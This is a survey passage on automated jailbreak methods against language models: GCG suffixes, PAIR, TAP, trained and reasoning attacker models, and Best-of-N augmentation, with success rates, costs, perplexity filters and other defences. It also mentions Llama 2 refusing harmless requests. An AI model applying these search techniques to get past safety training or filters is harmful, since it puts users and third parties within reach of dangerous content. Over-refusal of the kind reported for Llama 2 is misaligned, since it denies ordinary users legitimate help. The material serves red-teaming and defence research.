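The number of requests a suffix works on also varies widely within a single model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. The most universal suffixes dominate the information that reaches the last few tokens before the reply. Selecting for this property made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. Suppressing it in the model at least halved the attack's success.

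### A loss that stands in for harm

GCG's loss measures the probability of a chosen opening to the reply, and a model can produce that opening without then giving harmful content. A weak judge will count such replies as successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same attacks on Qwen2.5-0.5B in two ways. The success rate was 93% when every reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 63% when GPT-4o judged the replies by their meaning.

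*Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates for Llama 2 7B on one benchmark that range from 24% to the 88% that Zou and colleagues reported. Differences in judging and the randomness of the search may help explain this variation.

When the loss covers several requests, it also misdirects the search. After a suffix works on an easy request, the loss for that request stays above zero, so the search keeps optimizing for that request while harder ones go unsolved. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose suffixes partly by their loss on the hardest requests. They also split the usual 500 rounds into ten short runs of 30 rounds, then continued the best four for 50 rounds each. On Llama 2 7B this raised success from 44% to 79% without adding rounds. A single long run easily gets stuck, and *ADAPT* likewise found that runs from the same starting text often ended with quite different results.

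### Text that a filter can spot

GCG has no reason to prefer readable text, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish. Jain and colleagues showed how easily a filter can catch them. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and its logarithm is the average surprise per token:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{0:i-1})$$

The perplexity filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in the benchmark, so only the suffix could trigger it. Across five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got through. A second version of the filter checked the text in windows of ten tokens and blocked all of the GCG prompts.

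With perplexity added to its loss, GCG rarely found suffixes that both worked as attacks and had low perplexity. At the largest perplexity weight that still left the attack effective, only about 20% of the prompts passed the windowed perplexity filter. Ten-token suffixes did somewhat better than 20-token ones, with 52% succeeding before filtering and 32% getting past the filter.

The filter's weakness is false positives. On average it flagged 6% of ordinary instructions when it checked whole prompts and 9% when it checked windows. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to reject so many legitimate requests, and suggested using high perplexity to prompt further checks or to identify malicious users.

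Perplexity filtering works well against GCG's gibberish, but it doesn't stop searches that produce readable text. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) builds a prompt piece by piece and considers only continuations to which a model assigns high probability. This keeps the text fluent and also shrinks the search. If each token must have a probability above 1/τ, there can be at most τ choices at each step, because the probabilities sum to 1. The strongest version succeeded on 99.7% of requests on average across a large set of open models.

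### GCG on newer models

Suffixes optimized on open models mostly no longer work on the leading closed models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave GCG and other attacks transferred from open models 15 attempts on each of 100 requests. With GPT-4o, GCG suffixes worked on 15 requests, while repeating the plain request 15 times worked on 7. With Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes worked on 2 and the plain request on 5. Differences this small could be due to chance.

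Hofer and colleagues found a similar drop for prompt injections. Suffixes that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Improved versions of GCG have much the same problem with transfer. A suffix that *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimized on Vicuna had an 82% success rate on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models.

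There are exceptions. Xiao and colleagues report that suffixes made on Llama 2 succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 45% of the time with ordinary GCG and 57% with their own version, though some of those requests might have succeeded without a suffix. Hofer and colleagues got at most 8% on the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Luo and Han's comparison, an attack called Adaptive, which pairs an optimized suffix with a hand-written template, reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o.

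For an attacker without the target's weights, the main obstacle is the difference between the substitute model and the target. Searching longer on the substitute doesn't remove that difference, and the 2023 results suggest that it can make transfer worse.

When the attacker has the model's weights, success depends heavily on the quality of the search. Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and succeeded on 4% of standard harmful requests and 12% of harmful coding requests. They used 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, less than a tenth of GCG's original search budget, so a fuller search might have done better. *Sockpuppetting* found GCG about as effective as the request alone on Gemma and Llama 3.1, though its version stopped early when progress stalled. *Claudini* (2026) reached 80% success on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a related model that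 screens content, using algorithms designed by an AI agent, compared with 48% for an earlier improvement on GCG.

Failing to find a working suffix is weak evidence that none exists. The clearest demonstration is in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), which attacked a version of Llama 3 8B trained to ignore injected instructions. Standard GCG found no working universal suffix, even with as much computation as Checkpoint-GCG, which optimizes a suffix against versions of the model saved during the defensive training and carries it forward from one to the next. Checkpoint-GCG's suffix worked 75% of the time on the first attempt. Outsiders rarely have those saved versions, and an attacker using the same amount of computation on only the final weights would have found no working universal suffix.

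## Search by an attacker model

GCG needs a model's weights, and its suffixes seldom work on the leading closed models. Someone who can only send messages to a model can instead use an attacker model to write the prompts. The attacker model uses the target's refusals to reword the request in ordinary language. People on Reddit and Discord did this by hand, but an attacker model can do it in seconds for a few cents.

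### PAIR

The best-known method of this kind is Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt and a short assessment of how it improves on the previous one.
2. The target model answers.
3. The judge marks the answer as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, the answer and the mark join the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new candidate.

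The target receives each candidate in a new conversation, so only the attacker has a record of earlier failures. A chain of revisions is called a stream. Chao and colleagues ran 30 streams of up to three attempts for each request, or at most 90 attempts.

Suppose the streams run one after another, the first seven fail, and the eighth succeeds on its second attempt. The search has made 7 × 3 + 2 = 23 attempts. Each attempt takes one call to the attacker, one to the target and one to the judge, so the 23 attempts take 69 calls. A search that never succeeds makes 270 calls.

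The table shows the results on 100 harmful requests, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as attacker and Llama Guard as judge. Chao and colleagues averaged attempts over successful searches only. The last column also includes the failed searches, at 90 attempts each.

| Target | Success rate | Attempts per successful search | Attempts per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
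| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | no success in 9,000 |

Claude Instant took about 24 times as many attempts per success as GPT-4 when failures are included. The published average excludes failures, which makes Claude Instant look easier to break than GPT-4. Chao and colleagues attributed the poor results on Llama 2 and Claude to those models' extensive safety training.

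Llama Guard misses many real successes, so the true success rates may be higher. False positives can't have been common on the hardest targets, since Llama Guard counted as successes only 4 of roughly 8,900 responses from Llama 2 and none of the 9,000 from Claude 2.1.

Against Vicuna, a PAIR search took 34 seconds on average and cost about $0.03. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor and succeeded on 56% of requests, according to the same judge.

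Revision contributed less than the design suggests. Most successes came on the first or second attempt of a stream, and further revisions helped less and less. In streams of more than 50 attempts, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Chao and colleagues therefore chose many short streams over a few long ones.

### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, replaced the separate streams with a branching tree. In their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a second helper model called the evaluator does two jobs. Each round works as follows:

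1. The attacker writes four revisions of every prompt kept from the previous round.
2. The evaluator discards revisions that no longer ask for the same information as the original request.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a success and ends the search.
4. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

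The topic check is there because an attacker model can drift toward a harmless question. The target will answer it, but the answer is useless to the searcher.

In an example run, the attacker writes four prompts in the first round and the evaluator discards one. The target answers the other three, but none of them succeeds. In the second round, the attacker writes four revisions of each of the three, 12 in all. The evaluator discards three, and the seventh of the remaining nine succeeds. By then the search has called the target 10 times, the attacker 16 times and the evaluator 26 times (16 topic checks and 10 scores). If the evaluator never discarded anything and no prompt succeeded, a full search would call the target and the attacker 340 times each and the evaluator 680 times.

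Papers usually report only the calls to the target, which makes TAP look cheaper than it is. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 as the evaluator, so checking whether a prompt was on topic required a call to a leading commercial model. The check saves money only if the target calls it prevents cost more than the checks. The check is more clearly useful when the target's provider limits or monitors attempts.

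Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker for both. The averages here include failed searches:

| Target | TAP success | TAP attempts | PAIR success | PAIR attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
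| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

PAIR's success rates differ from those in its own paper because Mehrotra and colleagues used different requests, another attacker model and a more lenient judge. PAIR and TAP also had different search limits. PAIR averaged exactly 60 attempts on Llama 2, where every search failed, so 60 was presumably its maximum, while TAP could make many more. Longer searches may therefore explain some of TAP's lead on Claude 3 Opus, but not its lead on the GPT-4 models, where it succeeded more often with fewer attempts.

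In tests on GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote one revision per prompt instead of four, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran that version 40 times per request and counted a request as successful if any run worked. Removing only the topic check lowered the success rate to 72% and raised the average number of attempts from 22.5 to 55.4. One likely reason for the lower success rate is that off-topic prompts took some of the ten places that useful ones would have filled.

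Adding Llama Guard as a filter on the target's replies made little difference in most cases. TAP's success rate fell from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and from 60% to 44% on Claude 3 Opus.

### What the attacker model contributes

An attacker model writes readable text, which gets past filters that catch gibberish. A perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, but reduced GCG's from 56% to 3%. On GPT-3.5, however, PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%. Readable prompts also transferred better in some cases. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Almost none of the prompts from either method worked on Llama 2 or Claude.

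A language model has also learned from human writing how people persuade one another, so it starts with a higher p: its first guesses are far more likely to work than random strings of tokens. PAIR's attacker received instructions based on role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority, and role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. When Chao and colleagues removed the worked examples from the instructions, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessments of each revision lowered the success rate by only six points.

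If good first guesses matter most, a search might not need revision. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which wrote 1,000 independent candidate prompts for each of 200 HarmBench requests. Two small open models stood in for the target and answered every candidate five times each. A classifier judged the answers, and only the 30 best candidates for each request went to the real target. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of requests on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak-Zero also beat PAIR when both had the same budget.

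The developer of the target would see at most 30 attempts per request, but the search behind them produced 1,000 prompts and 10,000 practice responses. As with GCG, the attacker does most of the work on hardware they control, and the search is useful only if prompts transfer from the practice models to the target. They transferred less well to newer models. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 57% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 14% to 23% with GPT-5 at its two lowest reasoning settings. At the medium setting it succeeded on none, and the system rejected most prompts with an error message before the model produced any output. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked these prompts.

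The choice of attacker model mattered far more than its instructions. When Jailbreak-Zero used PAIR's instructions against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 33% of requests with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and 96.5% with Gemma 3 27B. Replacing those instructions with Jailbreak-Zero's own changed each figure by less than three percentage points.

### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attack's success depends on the capability of the attacker and target models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using PAIR, TAP and two other methods. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so they first trained the attackers further to remove their refusals. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic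 subjects.

Better exam scores went with better attacks, in nearly a straight line. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. If a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

and the typical relationship between the gap and success was

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

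Here ASR is the share of requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded, measured with the best of the four methods for each attacker-target pair. If both models score 50%, the formula predicts success on 31% of requests. It predicts 72% if the attacker scores 73% and the target 50%, and 7.5% if those scores are reversed.

A longer search might still succeed when the success rate after 25 attempts is low. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a fall in that rate from 31% to 7.5% would mean that the chance per attempt had dropped from about 1.5% to 0.3%, and about five times as many attempts would bring the rate back to 31%. In practice, more would be needed because requests differ in difficulty and additional attempts do little for the hardest ones.

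Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. PAIR's failure on Llama 2 therefore reflects that model's safety training more than its capability. Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of its resistance made it less useful to ordinary users. Later Llama models were about as hard to jailbreak as their exam scores predicted.

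An attacker model's exam scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion and an understanding of people may make a model a good attacker, though they point out that a correlation with exam scores can't establish this. A better judge made it easier to pick out the best of 25 prompts but hardly changed how often at least one of them worked.

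The formula implies that human red-teamers will become less effective as target models overtake them in capability, and that a deployed model becomes less secure whenever a more capable open model comes out, even if the deployed model itself doesn't change.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can plan an attack over a whole conversation. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models. Each conversation began with a greeting and lasted ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could build rapport and escalate gradually. Three language models rated every reply for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak.

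The study's headline success rate of 97% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that drew a top-rated reply from at least one pairing of attacker and target. Each request was tried with 36 pairings, which produced 360 replies. The success rate per reply was far lower. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most successes, only 7.9% of replies got the top rating.

The attackers' success rates differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-rated reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Success also varied widely by target, with at least one attacker succeeding on 90% of requests for DeepSeek-V3, 61% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

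Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential because DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, drew only four top-rated replies out of 900 as an attacker. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one non-reasoning attacker and a small subset of requests, and that attacker's average harm score was higher than that of Qwen3, a reasoning model. Reasoning is clearly not enough by itself. The attackers also mostly used persuasive strategies suggested in their instructions, and they did not seem able to succeed when they were given only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target.

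A simple defense worked fairly well in a small test. The researchers ended every message to the target with a fixed reminder to refuse if the conversation had moved toward harm. With the reminder, only 5 of 900 prompts from DeepSeek-R1 succeeded. The researchers did not measure how often it made the target refuse legitimate requests.

### Training the attacker

The capability gap applies to general-purpose models that have not been trained to jailbreak. Such training can make a model much better at jailbreaking without making it more capable overall. Perez and colleagues had already improved their question writer with reinforcement learning, and *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used the same approach to turn a safety-trained model into an attacker that could pursue goals that were not part of its training.

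Jailbreak-Zero also trains its attacker, though its results on GPT-4o and Claude came from the untrained version. It uses direct preference optimization, which trains the attacker on pairs of prompts so that it becomes more likely to write the better one. The better prompts had drawn harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B in all five attempts, and the worse ones in no more than three. Training raised the share of the attacker's prompts that succeeded all five times from 21% to between 48% and 56%. These prompts could ask for anything within a broad category of harm, so success was easier than it would be if the attacker had to get an answer to one particular request.

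The attacker was trained on examples from nine of the 14 categories, and its success rate also rose on the other five. With too many examples, it began to overfit to the nine training categories. Training also made its prompts slightly less varied, though they were less repetitive than those Perez and colleagues had found. Removing near-duplicates from the training data made the prompts more varied than they had been before training, but lowered the success rate by a few points.

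An attacker model can also learn during the attack. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, divided 120 attempts per request into rounds and adjusted the attacker's weights after each round. On hard requests nearly every attempt fails, so scoring attempts only as success or failure gives the attacker almost nothing to learn from. Red-TTT therefore gives partial credit for replies that move toward an answer. It also learns mostly from the best few prompts, because the search needs only one success. When the researchers replaced this focus on the best prompts with a standard rule that rewards every above-average prompt, success on Llama 3 8B fell from 66% to 50%, almost the same as with no learning.

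The attacker was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024. The table shows its success rate after 120 attempts, averaged over four targets, with and without the earlier reinforcement learning that produced a version called Jailbreak-R1:

| Attacker | Weights fixed during the attack | Weights updated during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 57% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 61% | 79% |

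Training before the attack and learning during it each helped, and together they doubled the success rate. In the one case that Hu, Li and colleagues examined in detail, the ordinary attacker with fixed weights needed about 17 times as many attempts to match Red-TTT. The classifier used to measure success also supplied part of the training signal, which could have inflated the results, but a separate judge ranked the methods in the same order.

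One of the four targets was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model far more capable than the attacker. Jailbreak-R1 with updated weights succeeded on 76.5% of requests against it, compared with 27% for the ordinary attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula might not cover trained attackers, and these results suggest it doesn't.

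Training an attacker model costs money before the first attempt, but that cost can be spread over more targets if the attacker also works on models it was not trained against. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier attackers that often did poorly on newer models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports better transfer, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Its attacker, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, also worked on six other targets it was not trained against. Individual prompts transfer less well. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's own trained attacker, reports that prompts specialized to one model do not always work on another. A trained attacker can write new prompts for each target, so it may remain useful after its old ones stop working.

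## Best-of-N sampling of prompt variations

Hughes and colleagues introduced best-of-N jailbreaking in 2024. It uses no attacker model and is close to the simplest search that could work. A program makes random changes to the form of a request, sends the result to the target model and has a judge grade the response. After a failure, it goes back to the original request and makes new random changes. It stops at the first success or after N attempts. No attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so an attacker can run all N at once.

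The random changes, or augmentations, leave the request readable. In text, they shuffle the middle letters of longer words, capitalize letters at random and alter a few percent of the characters. For images, the program writes the request in a picture and varies the font, size, color, position and background. For speech, it varies the speed, pitch, volume and background sound.

### The 2024 results

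Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people then reviewed every response it had passed. A response counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded in text:

| Target | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
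|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each of the 159 requests once in plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. Both are 2024 models, well behind today's.

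The final figures are probably a little low. A search stopped as soon as the judge passed a response, and if a reviewer later rejected that response, the request counted as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 level off.

Images were harder to exploit than text. With up to 7,200 attempts, the success rate for images ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o it was 56%, compared with 87% for text. With speech, the method succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% of those to GPT-4o's voice interface.

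Best-of-N sampling succeeded less often against two defended models, but it still worked on both. Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, limited the success rate to 52% on a small Llama model. Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defenses, limited it to 5%, but the rate rose to 67% when the researchers added a system prompt written for the purpose. Cygnet cut off most of the harmful responses, but only after some of the information had come out.

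Hughes and colleagues report that 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $8.66, including the target's responses and the automatic judging but not the human review. They don't say whether this covers one request or all 159. It almost certainly covers all 159, because for one request it would mean nearly nine cents per attempt, far too much for a short reply and a grade.

Even then, $9 is probably too low. The published costs rise tenfold between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but they should rise by less, because requests leave the search once they succeed. The researchers may have divided the bill for a full run evenly among its steps, which would understate the cost of the early steps, when most requests were still active. Even at five times the published price, each of the 78 or so successes would have cost about 55 cents.

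### Why random changes help

Resending the plain request also works occasionally. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, conclude from similar behavior in open models that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. Augmentation helps much more. After 500 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on about 24% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% with GPT-4o. Resending the plain request 500 times at the same temperature succeeded on roughly 7%, 3% and 19%. (The paper's text seems to swap the Claude and GPT-4o results, which contradicts its own cost table.)

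If every attempt uses a fresh variation, p for a request is the average success probability across variations. The variance that augmentations add to the input, which Hughes and colleagues credit, helps only by raising this average. Suppose the plain request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, nine variations in ten never succeed, and the tenth succeeds 30% of the time. The average is then 3%, 30 times the plain request's rate, even though most variations do worse than the plain request.

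Randomness in the model's answers matters less than variation in the prompts. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered Best-of-N's success rate after 10,000 attempts by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If neither the prompt nor the sampling varies, however, repeated attempts add nothing. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their early experiments had sent an identical prompt 100 times at temperature 0, so the 100 responses amounted to one attempt. Because each response looked normal by itself, they now recommend counting the distinct responses in any Best-of-N test.

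Hughes and colleagues could not find what the successful variations had in common. They gave the target models lists of successful and failed variations, but the models identified no difference. There may still be a difference in the models' internal activations. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured how often individual variations worked on small open models and trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to predict this rate before the model answered. On new data, the probe explained 69% of the differences in success rate, on a logarithmic scale, among variations of the same request.

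This evidence has two weaknesses. Biroli mostly added noise to the model's numerical representation of the input, rather than scrambling letters. When people checked a sample of the responses that the main judge had flagged as harmful, they found only 14% of them harmful. Biroli repeated the analyses with a stricter judge and reports that the main patterns held, but the absolute rates changed. If the result extends to ordinary text variations, outsiders have to search blindly only because they can't see the model's activations.

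Some requests are harder than others on almost every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took, the rankings for different models usually had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. The number of attempts for a single request still varied by orders of magnitude between runs, and luck accounts for much of this variation. Even if every attempt has the same probability p of success, the luckiest 5% of searches finish within about 0.05/p attempts and the unluckiest 5% need more than 3/p, a nearly 60-fold range.

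### How reliable a found prompt is

A success shows that a prompt worked once. The roughly 30% repeat rate that Hughes and colleagues found for text prompts, by sending each one another 100 times, varied by model, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Image prompts repeated their success 25% of the time and audio prompts 15%. (The paper's introduction gives about 20% overall.)

A 30% repeat rate is poor for a prompt that supposedly works, but it is far better than a fresh variation would do on a hard request. The search favors good variations: one that succeeds with probability p turns up among the found prompts in proportion to p, and it then repeats its success with probability p. For any one request, the average repeat rate is therefore

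$$\frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar p}$$

where the bars mean averages over all variations. If every variation had the same 1% chance, a found prompt would repeat its success 1% of the time, and the search would have found only a lucky response. If each variation either always worked or never did, found prompts would work every time. The measured rates fall between these extremes, so the search does find better-than-average prompts but usually needs a lucky response as well. At temperature 0, which removes most of that luck, found prompts tended either to work consistently or to fail consistently.

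An attacker who wants one answer needs a prompt to work only once. A prompt that has worked once is less useful to anyone who copies it than the reusable templates people shared in 2023, and it can mislead a developer who tries to confirm a reported jailbreak. If a prompt works 30% of the time, a developer who tests it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and would need nine tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work.

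Other attacks have the same problem. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten responses to each jailbreak prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible harm score. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a prompt as a jailbreak only if it succeeds in all of k repeated tests. With k = 5, a prompt with a 30% success rate would pass about once in 400 tries. This standard is sensible for a prompt that someone means to reuse, but it would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who needs only one answer.

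An attacker could also send each variation several times before moving on. Biroli calculates the success rate for N variations with M responses to each:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}(N,M)=\Big\langle 1-\big[\langle(1-p_{b,a})^M\rangle_a\big]^N\Big\rangle_b$$

Here p with subscripts b and a is the chance that variation a of request b succeeds, and the angle brackets are averages over variations and then over requests. In the earlier example, where one variation in ten works 30% of the time, two fresh variations both fail 94.1% of the time, while one variation sent twice fails both times 94.9% of the time. The difference is small because successes are rare. Biroli estimates that repeating a variation is nearly as good as drawing a new one for the first 2 to 15 responses, depending on the model, after which repeating helps less. Since scrambling text takes almost no compute, a fresh variation is normally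 the better choice.

### Adding a prefix

Best-of-N can also be combined with other attacks. Hughes and colleagues put a fixed prefix before every request and applied the random changes to both. For GPT-4o and the Gemini models, they found the prefix with a version of PAIR that revises only the prefix. This failed on Claude in text, so there they used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The Claude prefix contained 100 examples and worked on only 6.3% of requests by itself. The combination did far better:

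| Target | Best-of-N, 6,000 attempts | With prefix, 6,000 attempts | Attempts with prefix to match Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2% | 89.2% | 218 |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 96.9% | 149 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.7% | 56.6% | 353 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.9% | 93.7% | 71 |

According to the paper's introduction, the prefix cut the number of attempts needed on Claude from 6,000 to 274, which is about a 22-fold improvement. The paper's claim of a 28-fold improvement instead matches the figure of 218 attempts in its appendix.

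Using fewer attempts may not cost less. If the 100 examples averaged 300 tokens each, they would add 30,000 tokens to every attempt, or nine cents at an assumed $3 per million tokens. The 218 attempts would then cost about $20, enough to pay for 6,000 ordinary attempts at a third of a cent each. The comparison also leaves out the earlier Best-of-N searches, run on other requests, that produced the examples.

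### Surface noise and structural changes

Scrambling a request's letters changes its appearance but not its structure. Zhang and colleagues compared scrambling with a structural change, recasting the request as a code-completion task. They used 100 HarmBench requests with 100 attempts each, mainly on small open models. The defenses they tested included SAGE, which instructs the target model to assess a request before answering it.

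With SAGE protecting Llama 3.1 8B, 100 character-level variations raised success by only 3 percentage points. One hundred attempts with the code version raised it by 62 points, from 4.7% for a single attempt to 67%. But this was not a search over 100 structures: the program sent the same code prompt 100 times and relied on randomness in the responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran further tests to separate the form of the request from the variety of the prompts. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once, with no defense, with SAGE, and with Llama Guard 3 as a filter on the input:

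| Prompts | No defense | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character variations | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| One code prompt, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code prompts made from paraphrases | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE was vulnerable to the code form. Varying the code prompt as well made no clear difference, and scrambling letters did no better than repeating the plain request. Repetition helps against SAGE because the target model writes its safety assessment and its answer in one response, so each attempt is another chance for it to misjudge the request. In a later run, setting the temperature to 0 cut successful requests from 59 to 16 with SAGE, but only from 96 to 83 with no defense.

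Llama Guard gives an identical prompt the same verdict every time, so resending a blocked prompt 100 times didn't help, but varying it did. Paraphrasing succeeded on 52 requests, compared with 16 for scrambling letters. Scrambling got at least one prompt past the filter for 53 requests, but the target model often didn't give a harmful answer to those prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tried standardizing capitalization and spacing before filtering, but all 100 character variations remained distinct.

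Random variation works to the extent that it changes something the defense depends on. The case for structural changes is weaker when judged by usefulness, because only 24 of the 67 successes against SAGE gave specific, usable details. On Gemma 2 9B, the code prompt succeeded on 15 requests but produced usable details on only one.

### Newer models

Best-of-N remained effective on several models released after the original tests. In an online discussion of their paper, Hughes and colleagues reported 69.2% success after 3,000 attempts on o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that random augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini started behind ADV-LLM, a learned attack, but overtook it by the 15th attempt.

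The clearest result on deployed systems comes from a copyright study, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It reports attempts in August and September 2025 to make four commercial models reproduce books from their training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. With Best-of-N, Claude 3.7 Sonnet continued the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book after 258 attempts, and GPT-4.1 did so after 5,179. A program could check each response for success by comparing it with the book, which nearly eliminates false positives.

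After the models succeeded on the opening, the researchers asked them to keep going. Claude produced 95.8% of the book almost word for word, but GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. These were single runs with different settings, so the two counts give only a rough idea of how rare success was on each model.

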